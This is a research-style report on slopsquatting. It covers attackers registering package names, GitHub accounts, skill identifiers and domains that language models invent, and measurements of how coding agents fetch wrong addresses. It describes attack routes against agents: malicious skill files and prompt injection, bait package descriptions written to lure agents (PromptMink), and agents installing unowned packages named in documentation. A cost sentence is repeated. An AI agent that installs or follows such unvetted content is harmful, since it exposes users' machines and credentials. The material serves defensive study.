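People also confuse commands with packages when they write documentation. In July 2025 Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido followed the instructions for MikroORM, a database library, and typed `npx mikro-orm-esm`. The npx tool comes with npm and runs a command from a package on the user's computer. If it can't find the command there, it offers to download a package of that name from the registry. No such package existed, and Eriksen realised that anyone could have published one.

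In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes how Aikido then searched the whole npm registry for similar commands. Aikido claimed 14 of the names that month and had claimed 128 by January 2026. By then the placeholders had 121,539 downloads, and three of them accounted for 79%.

| Command that people ran | Package that provides it | Downloads of the placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| `openapi-generator-cli` | `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli` | 48,356 |
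| `cucumber-js` | `@cucumber/cucumber` | 32,110 |
| `depcruise` | `dependency-cruiser` | 15,637 |

Like `huggingface-cli`, all three are real commands that come with a package of another name.

The busiest placeholder averaged about 6,900 downloads a month, compared with roughly 10,000 for `huggingface-cli`. A wrong command in ordinary documentation can therefore attract traffic on a similar scale to the best-known invented package. Models may have written some of the documentation and agents may have run some of the commands, so this isn't a purely human baseline. But the names came from the developers of the real packages.

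Most of the placeholders attracted hardly any users. Eriksen estimates that every new version of an npm package gets 60 to 100 downloads from scanners and mirrors. The 125 names outside the top three averaged about 200 downloads each, which scanners and mirrors alone could produce after two or three releases, though Aikido had held many of these names for only a short time. Names mentioned in more places did not reliably get more downloads. `styleguidist` appeared in 246 npm packages and got 805 downloads, while `cucumber-js` got more downloads despite appearing in only 28.

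An attacker with a long list of invented names would face the same problem, because most of the names would probably attract no users and the list wouldn't show which ones were worth registering.

### A list that leaked by accident

The best evidence on whether anyone registers such names without being prompted comes from a mistake. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent the names that all five models in the test had invented to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that scans packages for malware. The next day, Churilov accidentally put the same list in a public code repository and an open archive. Churilov noticed in July but did not remove every copy under the project's control until 7 November, and another user's copy of the repository still contains the list. The archived version had 20 downloads.

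Churilov then used the leak as a natural experiment. If publishing invented names leads people to register them, the leaked names should have been registered more often than similar names that had stayed private. Churilov wrote down the groups and the main test before looking up any names in the registries.

The published group had 104 universal names. Thirteen had also appeared in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, and the other 91 were only in the leaked list. The main comparison group had 128 unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented. To make the comparison fair, Churilov sorted the names into categories by length and by how often models wrote them, and used only the categories with names from both groups.

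| Comparison | Published names registered | Unpublished names registered |
|---|---|---|
| Similar length and frequency | 0 of 87 | 2 of 101 |
| All invented names | 1 of 104 (1.0%) | 24 of 2,178 (1.1%) |

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. Among the unpublished names, the median delay before registration was 89 days. Publishing names had no visible effect on registrations, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large one. The 95% confidence interval for the main comparison runs from 6.9 percentage points fewer registrations to 2.5 points more, a range that includes a tripling from a base rate of 1%. Churilov calculated that the groups were large enough to reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10.5%.

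Two other features of the leak make an effect hard to see. Few people seem to have found the list, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if someone published invented names prominently. Many of the leaked names also could not be registered. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left only 41 of the more than 100 Python names on the original list open to registration.

The experiment also had no comparison group of plausible names that models don't invent. Ordinary developers publish new packages every day and may choose a short, sensible name whether or not a model has ever written it, so nobody can say whether 1% in six months is more than chance would produce.

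Little is known about what people put under the 25 names. Churilov did not inspect the files in 22 of the packages. Another is an empty placeholder whose publisher says it reserves the name. The only published name that was registered had appeared in the second version of the paper, and its package contains no code. A curious reader or a defender could have registered it.

The last of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm has since removed it. Churilov estimates that all the model answers in the study cost about $1,160, and registering a package is free, so cost does not explain why only one package carried malware.

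Cost does not explain why there was only one, because registering a package is free and Churilov estimates that all the model answers in the study cost about $1,160.

### Names that had carried malware before

Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 package names that someone had used to publish malware before the test. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malicious packages with its own placeholders. The other ten had been on PyPI, which no longer hosts those packages.

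This could mean attackers had been collecting names from earlier models. But attackers also choose names that sound plausible to people, and a model that has learned the same naming conventions will generate some of them independently. The models could also have picked up the names from reports about the malware. Nobody has published answers from older models that would show whether the models or the attackers used the names first.

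Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting because models keep suggesting them after a registry has removed the malware. The danger from the 13 npm names is small for now. As long as npm keeps its placeholders, no one else can publish under those names, and a user who installs one gets a harmless package.

Some of the packages recorded as malware come from security researchers rather than criminals. Companies pay rewards, known as bug bounties, to researchers who show that the company is vulnerable, and some researchers show this by publishing packages that report back when a company's computers install them. Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, which keeps a database of malicious packages, checked the packages added between October 2024 and January 2025 to OSV, a public database of software flaws and malware. McCarty attributed between 25% and 41% of them to such researchers.

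### When a case counts as slopsquatting

An attacker who registers a name that a model has invented is slopsquatting only if the attacker is targeting people or agents who follow the model's suggestion. Showing this requires a model's answer from before the registration that contains the name, and some reason to think the attacker chose the name because of such answers.

Investigators can sometimes establish afterwards whether models were inventing a name before the attacker registered it. Companies withdraw their old models, but anyone can still run an open model released before the malicious package. If that model writes the name in response to an ordinary question, it can't have learned the name from the package. Motive is harder to prove, but investigators can at least check whether the attacker could have found the name more easily, such as by misspelling a popular package or copying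 a name from a company's code.

The malicious npm package among Churilov's 25 registrations passes the test on dates, but its author's reason for choosing the name is unknown. The invented name `react-codeshift`, which has an unusually clear history, was never used in an attack because Eriksen claimed it first, as Durnas recounts in *What is Slopsquatting?*. None of the main reports on attacks that security companies have publicly called slopsquatting includes a model's answer from before the package was registered.

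### `unused-imports` and PhantomRaven

In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 total downloads and named the campaign PhantomRaven. Each package contained only a harmless greeting, but it listed a dependency at an outside web address. During installation, npm fetched code from that address and ran it. Many security tools ignore such addresses, so they showed the packages as having no dependencies.

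One of the packages was `unused-imports`. The real package is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an add-on for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes. OSV's *MAL-2025-48781* (2025) describes code in `unused-imports` that ran during installation and looked for access tokens, and advises treating any computer with that package as fully compromised.

Koi Security wrote that the attacker had picked package names that AI assistants invent, and that victims had installed the packages on the advice of AI. Its report includes no prompts or model answers to support either claim. Instead, the company argues that an assistant "might suggest" `unused-imports` as a simpler form of the real name.

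That is plausible, but developers were already writing `unused-imports` themselves. ESLint's traditional configuration files let them omit the `eslint-plugin-` prefix, so the short name appears in many projects that use the add-on. Babel, which converts JavaScript for older browsers, has a similar rule, and many other PhantomRaven names are shortened names of Babel add-ons. A person or a simple script could have collected these names from public code. A model might also copy the short name from such files into an install command, as models do with `cv2`.

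Many of the other names on Koi Security's list contain company names, such as Airbnb, GitLab and Twilio, and look like names of internal packages. This suggests a different method called dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a public package under the name of a company's private one. The attacker gives it a very high version number so that the company's tools will install it instead. The malicious version of `unused-imports` was numbered 9.9.0, and Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* describes another package in the campaign that reached version 99.0.0.

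Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, tracked 88 more packages that appeared between November 2025 and February 2026. They also call the naming strategy slopsquatting, but describe it as using plausible, unclaimed names, which need not come from a model. They think the attackers chose names related to GraphQL, a language for requesting data, hoping that developers would leave out a prefix. Two other names belonged to a well-known programmer and a design agency.

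The campaign's author later contacted Misal and Raj and denied malicious intent. The author said the packages collected so much information because they were meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to support bug-bounty reports. McCarty, who had followed the author's work since 2024, also describes the author as a bug-bounty researcher who specialises in dependency confusion and uses typosquatting less often.

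Misal and Raj softened their wording and noted that the code did not appear to have sent out any actual passwords or keys. They still had good reason to classify the packages as malware, because the packages gave users no sign that they were part of an experiment, they came from more than 50 disposable accounts, and their author could change the code at any time without publishing a new version.

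Dependency confusion is therefore the better explanation for the campaign as a whole, though the author may have taken a few names from models. Durnas thinks slopsquatting is probably happening and gives `unused-imports` as an example, but acknowledges that Aikido can't prove what attackers intend with a name. In early February 2026, `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week, which Durnas suggests came from AI advice, old documentation or projects that already depended on it.

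### `events-channel`

The npm package `events-channel` is another candidate, which McCarty and Jenn Gile discussed on OpenSourceMalware's show on 4 June 2026. It had 168,000 downloads and was still available about ten days after McCarty had reported it to Microsoft, which owns npm. Gile called it a confirmed typosquat, and McCarty later used it as an example of a name that a model invents and an attacker then registers.

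McCarty's evidence was that several home-made MCP servers (small programs that connect models to other tools) used the package. People often write such programs with a model's help, so this is a reasonable lead. But McCarty did not know how the name had got into the code, and did not say whether any of the code was older than the package. A model might have invented the name, or found the malicious package in a search after the attacker published it.

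There are also simpler explanations. McCarty mentioned a 13-year-old package with almost the same name, and Node.js has a widely used module called `events`. ShieldedStack (2026) lists `events-channel` as an imitation of that module and says its author forged 15 years of development history in 28 minutes. Within weeks, OSV recorded two more malicious packages that it describes as imitations of `events`, `events-router` (*MAL-2026-4555*, 2026) and `events-runtime` (*MAL-2026-5528*, 2026). Nothing connects the three to one author, but they show that attackers were adding plausible words to a popular name, which requires no help from a model.

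The download count doesn't settle the matter, because an attacker who forges a project's history might also inflate its downloads. A better test would be to find the earliest public code that mentions `events-channel` and compare its date with the package's. Commit dates alone wouldn't be enough, since this attacker had faked them before.

### The flood of August 2026

In early August 2026, someone published more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. The packages downloaded a program that could take control of Windows, Mac and Linux computers. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* counts 789 different packages.

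The headline of OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* calls the campaign slopsquatting, but the article says only that the package names appear to be slopsquatted "or randomly generated". It doesn't report that any model suggested the names to a user.

Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes an attacker who seems to have automated the naming of packages, combining recurring terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" (short for "buy now, pay later") with other words. The attacker spread the packages over many disposable accounts so that npm couldn't remove them all by closing one account. Sonatype never mentions names invented by models.

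The attacker may have used a model to make up the names, but that alone wouldn't be slopsquatting, which works only if models also suggest the same names to other people who ask ordinary questions. Nobody has shown that this happens with any of these packages, and it would be surprising if it happened with hundreds of mechanical combinations.

OpenSourceMalware notes that the campaign focused on Russian financial companies and suspects it is linked to an earlier campaign that imitated particular organisations' packages. If so, the attacker may have hoped that the financial companies' own systems would install the packages by mistake.

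### Reaching agents without an invented name

Attackers can also get a model to recommend malware that already exists. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company ReversingLabs calls PromptMink and attributes to a group linked to North Korea. Over seven months the group published more than 300 versions of 60 packages, most of them for cryptocurrency developers.

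The campaign used bait packages that offered cryptocurrency functions and contained no malware, but depended on other packages that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed one of the malicious packages, the group replaced it with another and kept the bait, which could keep building a reputation.

The bait packages had long descriptions that praised how well they worked. Pezo thinks the descriptions may have been aimed at coding agents looking for a package to suit a task. In January 2026, a bot on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, wrote that it used one of the bait packages because the package had a function it needed. In February, a change to a cryptocurrency trading program added the same package, and the project's history lists Claude Opus as a co-author of the change.

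These are only two cases, and a co-author credit doesn't show whether Claude or a person chose the package. But the attackers clearly published the packages before models found them. In slopsquatting, an attacker has to find a name that a model has invented, whereas the PromptMink attackers chose their own names and, as Pezo points out, could test their package descriptions on the same agents they hoped to fool.

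Taking over an established package can reach far more people than either method. Gile found that such takeovers made up 60% to 65% of the records added to OpenSourceMalware's database in one week of May 2026. On 1 June, attackers compromised 32 Red Hat packages that together had about 80,000 weekly downloads. Eriksen's most downloaded placeholder had about 4,000 downloads in its latest week, and a newly registered name may have none. This probably helps explain why attackers have made so little visible use of invented names.

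A malicious package registered under an invented name can stay in the registry for weeks, because the name has no previous owner to complain. Attackers who take over a popular package usually have little time, because its real developers notice and raise the alarm.

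## What changes when agents fetch repositories, skills and web addresses themselves?

A developer who installs a package by hand types or pastes its name, and has a chance to notice that it looks wrong. When a coding agent installs the package, the developer often doesn't get that chance. Agents also download whole projects from GitHub, install skill files and open web pages, and the model often has to supply the address.

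Human review was never a strong safeguard, as Tschacher's test of typosquatting showed. Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* observes that when npx asks for permission to download a package, most people just press "y". But someone who visits a project's page before downloading it sees who owns it, how old it is and how many people use it. When an agent writes the address and fetches it in one step, nobody has a chance to check these details.

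People also provide a second check after the download. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a person who lands on a fake website still has to enter a password, download a file or run code before any harm occurs. An agent may read the page and act on it at once. Attackers can use prompt injection, which means writing text that a model mistakes for instructions from its user. They don't need to do this with a skill file, because an agent loads the file in order to follow it.

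### Install commands in companies' own documentation

A field test from August 2026 shows agents installing packages that nobody had checked. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes an account of the test, in which researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and the Fortune 500. They found 8,265 documentation files written for agents, all either llms.txt files or a longer variant. Of these, 120 pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Ars Technica's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) reports 227 install commands for unowned code.

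The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company contacted the server, and a few dozen other computers followed. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

This is better evidence than the download count for `huggingface-cli` because it shows that agents did the installing, though it doesn't show whether a person approved each command. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told Ars Technica that agents treat a vendor's documentation as "ground truth" and that the people supervising them don't question it either.

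TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists hallucinated documentation as one possible source of the names, along with human error, renamed or abandoned packages and copying mistakes. An agent that installs any package listed in the documentation will also install an invented one. The invented name `react-codeshift`, for instance, spread through skill files that people had copied without review.

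### Which part of the address is wrong

The address of a GitHub project contains the owner's account name, followed by the project name. Anyone can register an unused account name or web domain, but only the owner can add projects to the account, or pages and subdomains such as `docs.example.com` to the domain. Skills also have public marketplaces, such as ClawHub for the personal assistant OpenClaw. ClawHub carries more than 56,000 skills, and anyone can publish one under an unused name.

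Whether an outsider can exploit a wrong address therefore depends on which part of it the model got wrong.

| The model's mistake | Who can make the address work |
|---|---|
| A GitHub account that does not exist | Anyone |
| A missing project in somebody else's GitHub account | The holder of that account |
| An unregistered web domain | Anyone |
| A missing page or subdomain on a real domain | The owner of the domain |
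| An unregistered skill name | Anyone |

The largest figures in studies of invented addresses usually include every mistake in the table, but an attacker could claim far fewer of those addresses.

### Guessing who owns a project

People tend to remember a project's name but not its owner. If a user asks an agent to clone (download) a project by name alone, the agent has to fill in the owner.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give, from memory, the command to download each of 15 projects, and repeated every request 100 times. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and were attracting a lot of attention on GitHub at the time. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of the queries about recent projects and 0.9% of those about old ones.

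In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never named the right owner. Spira and colleagues attribute this to the models' training cutoffs, since a model that has never seen a project can only guess its owner. Four of the ten recent projects appeared in the last five weeks of 2025, almost certainly too late for any of the six models to have learned about them.

A newer model's training data will include the owners of these ten projects, but the same problem will arise with projects that appear after its cutoff. When a new project suddenly becomes popular, many people are downloading it for the first time.

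Some of the difference may come from popularity rather than age. Each of the five old projects had more than 180,000 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000, so the old projects must appear in far more training text. Testing moderately popular projects from 2017 would help separate the effects of age and popularity.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model remembered the project. One of the ten projects appeared in the second half of 2025, and three models named its owner in 35% to 77% of their answers. They may have seen the project in training, or they may have guessed the owner from its name, since the learned patterns that produce invented names also produce some correct ones.

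The most important figure for security is the share of answers that named an owner whose account anyone could have registered. For recent projects it was 27%, compared with the 92.4% above, and it ranged from 3% to 58% between projects. Many of the other wrong answers named an existing account unrelated to the project, or a placeholder such as "username". These answers could still waste the user's time or fetch the wrong code, but an outsider couldn't claim the address.

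Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all of GitHub, especially since the researchers chose projects that were new and popular. Someone who asks for a well-known older project, or who includes the owner's name, faces a much smaller risk.

### Whether the agent searches first

The models in that test had no tools, but most coding agents can search the web. Spira and colleagues also tested Cursor CLI, the command-line version of the coding agent Cursor, with three models and five recent projects. They collected 1,381 addresses from 1,500 requests. When the agent searched the web first, 93.4% of the addresses were correct, compared with 0.9% (4 out of 442) when it didn't.

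The models decided when to search, so this was not a randomised comparison. But a model has no other way to find the owner of a project it has never seen, so the search very probably made the difference. The 0.9% applies only to recent projects, since models usually know the owners of famous old ones. One of the five projects had a name that led searches to the wrong results, and with some wordings about half the addresses were wrong even though the agent had searched every time.

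Whether a model searched depended on how the user phrased the request. Each figure in this table comes from 100 requests, 20 for each of the five projects.

| Wording, followed by the project's name | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash was wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
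| "print a shell command to clone" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

Gemini 3 Flash nearly always searched when the user asked it to download the project, and hardly ever when the user asked it to write the command. GPT-5.2 behaved in much the same way, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched least often when told simply to clone the project. Perhaps a request for a line of text looks like something a model can answer without tools, though that wouldn't explain Claude's result. The researchers tried nine wordings of four types. Questions were the safest type, but even with those, as with the other three, at least one model was wrong more than half the time.

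The application also mattered. Without tools, GPT-5.1 named the wrong owner of a recent project 99.9% of the time. In Cursor CLI, given a plain request to clone such a project, GPT-5.1 and three other models searched in most runs and were wrong in only 1.5% to 8% of cases. Google's agent, Gemini CLI, searched in about 15% of 500 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It produced the right address in 11% of runs, a wrong one in 47% and none in the rest. Spira and colleagues conclude that the application is the critical variable, although Gemini CLI was also running an older model than the ones in Cursor.

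The model's behavior matters too. Inside the same application, Claude Opus 4.5 gave no wrong addresses in 155 usable runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong about 72% of the time. Sonnet found the right project whenever it searched, but it searched in fewer than a third of its runs. An agent that always had to look up an address before fetching it would not depend on whether the model happened to search.

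The researchers' controlled tests showed that harmful content in a wrongly fetched repository or skill could take over the agents they tested.

### Skills with two names

Skills cause a similar problem for a different reason. ClawHub lists every skill under a display title for people and a separate identifier for the installer. The two don't always match, just as `sklearn` doesn't match `scikit-learn`, so when a user asks for a skill by its title, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

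Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts the assistant settled on an identifier that had not belonged to any skill, and in the other 13 it found the right one. They then tried three of the skills in OpenClaw and two related assistants, where 85 of 90 attempts went wrong in the same way. (During the tests the researchers held the missing identifiers themselves and filled them with copies of the genuine skills, so that any stranger who made the same mistake would get what they wanted.)

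These rates are a poor guide to skills in general, because the researchers picked skills whose names seemed likely to cause errors. But the errors are harder to excuse than the wrong GitHub owners, because the correct identifier was in the marketplace and the assistant often didn't find it even when it searched there. A later training cutoff wouldn't necessarily help, since the errors come from how the marketplace names skills and how the assistant interprets those names.

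Installing the skill the user asked for isn't always safe either. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust Me, Import This* that a malicious skill file can steer which packages an agent picks during ordinary programming tasks.

When Spira and colleagues reported their results, most of the companies replied that the problem was outside the scope of their bug-bounty or security programmes. GitHub wrote that it intends to let people create repositories under available names, and that the risk came from models and agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI replied that their programmes exclude the content of models' answers, and Anthropic added that other companies had made the tested applications. OpenClaw's developers treat a skill as trusted once its user has installed it. Google filed a bug with the product team, and Cline, which makes a coding agent, said it would consider adding warnings.

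Bug-bounty rules are narrow, so a rejection doesn't mean that a company will do nothing. Most of these replies are also reasonable individually. GitHub can't know that a new account matches some model's guess, and a model's developer doesn't control what an application does with an address. But together the replies leave it unclear who should prevent an agent from fetching the wrong project.

### Web domains that models make up

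A phantom domain is an unregistered web domain that a model presents as belonging to a real organisation. To find such domains, Unit 42 used software to research the products and websites of 913 brands, including banks, shops, delivery companies and government services, and to write 685,339 prompts about them. It then ran the prompts at three temperature settings on two small, inexpensive models released in April and June 2025.

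The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses, of which 809,455 (37%) did not work. Unit 42 sorted these by which part of the address did not exist.

| What was missing | Share of dead addresses | Can an outsider claim it? |
|---|---|---|
| A page on a registered domain | 49.7% | No |
| A subdomain of a registered domain | 39.5% | No |
| The domain itself | 10.8% | Yes |

By this breakdown, about 87,630 of the addresses the models wrote, or roughly 4%, had an unregistered domain. Unit 42 nevertheless reports that anyone could register about 250,000 domains. Each address contains only one registrable domain, so 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 of them. The report doesn't explain the difference, so the larger number is best treated with caution.

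The model with fewer dead links produced registrable domains more often. Of the addresses from the April model, 45% led nowhere, compared with 27.5% for the June model. But the June model invented the domain itself in a fifth of its dead addresses, or about 5.5% of all the addresses it wrote. A company that compares models only by how many of their links work could pick the riskier one.

Raising the temperature to a very high setting increased the share of dead addresses to 43%, compared with about 33–35% at the two lower settings. About a third of the addresses didn't work even when the models chose almost only their most likely words.

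None of these percentages measures what ordinary users see. Unit 42 designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses of models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise or to complete a story with official-sounding details. One prompt asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, and a model that assumes such a page has a public address will make one up. The models were also small, dated from 2025 and had no search tool, so a current assistant that looks up links would probably do better.

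A further 13,229 addresses, or 0.6%, led to sites that security systems had already classed as malicious. Some of these may have come from a model's training data rather than being invented, but they are dangerous to the user either way.

### Did the attackers get the idea from a model?

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list to see whether anyone would register them. It describes five that someone registered 23 to 51 days after the models produced them. (The report's summary gives the shortest interval as 18 days, but none of the listed cases matches it.) One of the new sites imitated a postal service's marketplace and collected payment details. Another offered a malicious Android app under a national postal service's name.

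Unit 42 concludes from these cases that attackers are registering phantom domains to catch people and agents that models send there. But it hasn't shown that the attackers got the domains from a model, or even that models sent them victims, and the conclusion needs evidence of at least one of these.

Long before language models existed, criminals registered domains that combined brand names with words such as "login", "app" and "business", because such domains look official to people. Models have learned these naming conventions, as they have for package names, so a long list of domains they guess will include some that attackers later choose independently.

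Unit 42 doesn't report how many domains on its list were later registered, and the longer the list, the more would be registered for reasons unrelated to models. Suppose it watched 250,000 domains and one in a thousand was registered within two months for such reasons. That would produce 250 matches, from which it would be easy to pick five striking ones. Two of the five published cases are also betting domains that the same person or group registered within 18 minutes of each other.

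A sixth case counts against the claim. On 1 April 2025, an attacker registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates, 11 months before the models produced it in the study. Unit 42 presents this as proof that its method works, and writes that models and human attackers "independently converged" on the name. Independent convergence is the most natural reading, but it means this attacker didn't need a model. In another case, involving a European bank, the report describes a re-registration, so someone had already thought of that name.

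Unit 42 considers the fake postal marketplace its strongest case. The attacker had left files from an AI coding assistant on the server, including session logs. According to the report, the logs show the attacker using the assistant to copy the real shop's pages, write the site's code and build a tool for receiving stolen data. The report doesn't mention the attacker asking the assistant for a domain name, so this evidence doesn't show how the attacker chose the address.

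Both models came out well before the five later registrations, so they can't have learned those domains from news of the attacks. This doesn't hold for the bank in the Emirates, because the June model came out after that registration. The timing also doesn't show that the attackers copied the models.

Better evidence may not be easy to collect, but the server logs of a fake site could show visitors arriving from a chatbot or requests from an agent. Researchers could also track two groups of equally plausible domains, one that models produce and one that they don't, and compare how often attackers target each group. Churilov's test of package names also lacked such a comparison.

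Unit 42's parent company sells products that block suspicious domains, and the report recommends them at the beginning and the end, which is a reason to read its causal claim carefully. The method can be useful even if that claim is wrong. A bank that knows which domains a model associates with its name can monitor those addresses, and a month's warning is useful regardless of where the idea for a domain originated.

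### Invented links in generated code

Models also write web addresses into the programs they produce, and these addresses can stay there long after the conversation ends. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, tested four models with more than 400,000 prompts based on Stack Overflow questions. The models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

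Depending on the model, between 1.7% and 3.4% of the web domains in the models' code were free for anyone to register. This is close to the 4% in Unit 42's data, despite the very different prompts. One of the domains had expired after belonging to a real JavaScript package that still had several hundred downloads a week. A larger share of the GitHub accounts, 6% to 18%, didn't exist.

The models did worst with plugins for GitHub Actions, a service that tests and builds a project whenever its code changes. A project's configuration file names each plugin by its owner and repository, and the service fetches and runs it without asking for confirmation. When Li and Gao asked the models for such files, 70% to 96% of the plugins in them could not be found. Most of the missing plugins were in accounts that an outsider couldn't take over, but an outsider could have taken over 15% to 35% of the accounts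 involved. One model recommended 26 plugins from an account that didn't exist, so anyone who registered it could have supplied all 26.

Some of the invented links pointed to content-delivery networks, which deliver copies of files quickly to users around the world. Several of these networks will serve any npm package to a web page that links to it by name. Li and Gao found that, depending on the model, such links contained between 24 and 200 package names that didn't exist on npm. Anyone could have published a package under one of those names, and the link would then have started to work.

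Whoever tries to install an invented package gets an error message. If a web page instead loads the package through a content-delivery link, each visitor's browser requests the file when the page loads. If the file is missing, the browser records the error in a log that most visitors never open. The page may seem to work well enough for the developer to leave the link in place. If an attacker later publishes a package under the name in the link, its code can run in the browser of everyone who visits the page.

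## How does model output feed back into code and training data?

An invented name can stay in public code long after the conversation that produced it. Other developers copy the code, agents follow it as instructions, and AI companies collect it to train new models, so one mistake can lead more people and models to use the same name. Model-written code can also make some real packages more popular at the expense of others, even when every name is correct.

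### One invented name in 237 repositories

React is a library for building web interfaces. When its developers change how it works, users may have to make the same edit in hundreds of places, and a script called a codemod can do this for them. The npm package `jscodeshift`, from Facebook, runs codemods of any kind, and another, `react-codemod`, from the React team, contains codemods for React. The name `react-codeshift` combines their names, and no package had it until January 2026.

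In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen (2026) traces the name `react-codeshift` to a commit (a saved set of changes) made on 17 October 2025 in wshobson/agents, a GitHub repository of plugins for coding agents. The commit added 47 model-written skill files across 14 plugins, with no sign that anyone had reviewed them. At least two of the files, `react-modernization` and `dependency-upgrade`, told agents to run `react-codeshift` with npx. The commands included paths to specific codemods inside the package, in the same format as paths to real codemods.

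The evidence that a model invented the name is strong but indirect. A model wrote the files, and the name combines two real ones in a way typical of invented names, but nobody has published the conversation in which a model wrote it.

By the time Eriksen claimed the package name, it was in 237 repositories. Almost all of them were forks, which are copies of a whole repository under another user's account. About 100 forks kept the file at its original path, and one user had copied it into more than 30 repositories. One person had translated the file into Japanese, and another had replaced npx with bunx, a similar tool, but kept the package name. The 237 repositories therefore contain copies of a single mistake, and most of the people who copied it may never have opened the file.

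Anyone could have registered the name in the 89 days between the commit and 14 January 2026, when Eriksen published an empty package under it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for scanners and mirrors, and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files, because downloads of an unused placeholder normally fall to zero after the first day.

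That is plausible, but people or late scanners may account for some of them, and five days is a short period. The traffic was also far lower than that of Eriksen's busiest placeholders. An attacker who had registered `react-codeshift` would have reached a few computers a day at most, though each could have held passwords and keys.

### The source changed, but some copies did not

The maintainers of wshobson/agents have since corrected `react-modernization`. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated security audit, shows that a republished copy was using the real `jscodeshift` on 16 February, about a month after Eriksen claimed the invented name. The source file used `jscodeshift` and another real tool, `codemod`, when Snyk audited it on 7 March. The later version on Tessl's *react-modernization* page has no codemod commands in its main file and refers readers to a second file for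 detailed examples. These pages don't cover `dependency-upgrade`, so they don't show whether anyone has corrected that file.

Correcting the source was worthwhile because many people use it. Skills.sh, a public directory of skills, lists 36,800 stars for the repository and 8,800 installs of its *react-modernization* skill. However, a fork doesn't get the correction unless its owner brings it in. On 14 April 2026, at least one published copy still included an instruction for agents to run `react-codeshift`.

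An automated audit of that copy, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *react-modernization* (2026), rated it safe and listed `react-codeshift` among "official or community-recognized" packages. Gen Agent Trust Hub had given the corrected source file the same rating five weeks earlier. Snyk had attached a medium-risk warning to the corrected commands because they download and run scripts from GitHub. Someone who saw only Snyk's warning and the old copy's "safe" rating would have wrongly chosen the old copy.

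By April the package existed, so looking it up in the registry would not have revealed the mistake. Eriksen's placeholder protected everyone who ran the command, but it also prevented the error message that would have shown them the name was wrong.

### How an invented name can become training data

A model can produce `react-codeshift` by combining familiar names, even if it has never seen that name. If it was trained on the skill files, it could also reproduce the name directly from its training data. The first stage of training doesn't distinguish install commands that work from those that would fail, so a model learns from a command with an invented name as it does from any other.

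The number of copies probably matters less than it seems, because AI companies usually remove duplicate files before training and most of the forks contain the same file. The Japanese translation and the bunx version are more likely to survive as separate examples. News articles about the case also contain the name, but they say it was invented, so a model could learn from them to avoid it.

When somebody adds a feature or registers a package under a name that a model invented, earlier model answers that used the name begin to work. After Instant added `tx.create`, code that had called the missing method became correct, and later models could learn the method from working programs. But where anyone can register a package name, a stranger can be the one who makes the earlier answer work, and public code that uses the package looks the same whether the package is useful, empty or malicious.

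### When a wrong name fades and when it spreads

A simple formula shows what this kind of feedback depends on. The numbers below are made up for illustration. Suppose that a small share *s* of all references to some library use a wrong name. After another round of writing and training, the share becomes

s′ = (1 − a)s + a(1 − v)(p + ks)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| a | Share of new text that models write | 0.5 |
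| v | Share of models' errors that someone catches before publication | 0.8 or 0.1 |
| p | Rate at which models invent the wrong name afresh | 0.001 |
| k | Tendency to repeat the wrong name from training data | 3 |

People write the rest of the new text, and the formula assumes that they use the wrong name as often as before. If *k* is 1, models repeat the name exactly as often as it appears in their training data. If *k* is 3, they repeat it three times as often. The wrong name then spreads from zero as follows.

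| Wrong names per 10,000 references | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of errors caught | 1 | 2.4 | 3.4 | Settles at 5 |
| 10% of errors caught | 4.5 | 28 | 109 | Keeps growing |

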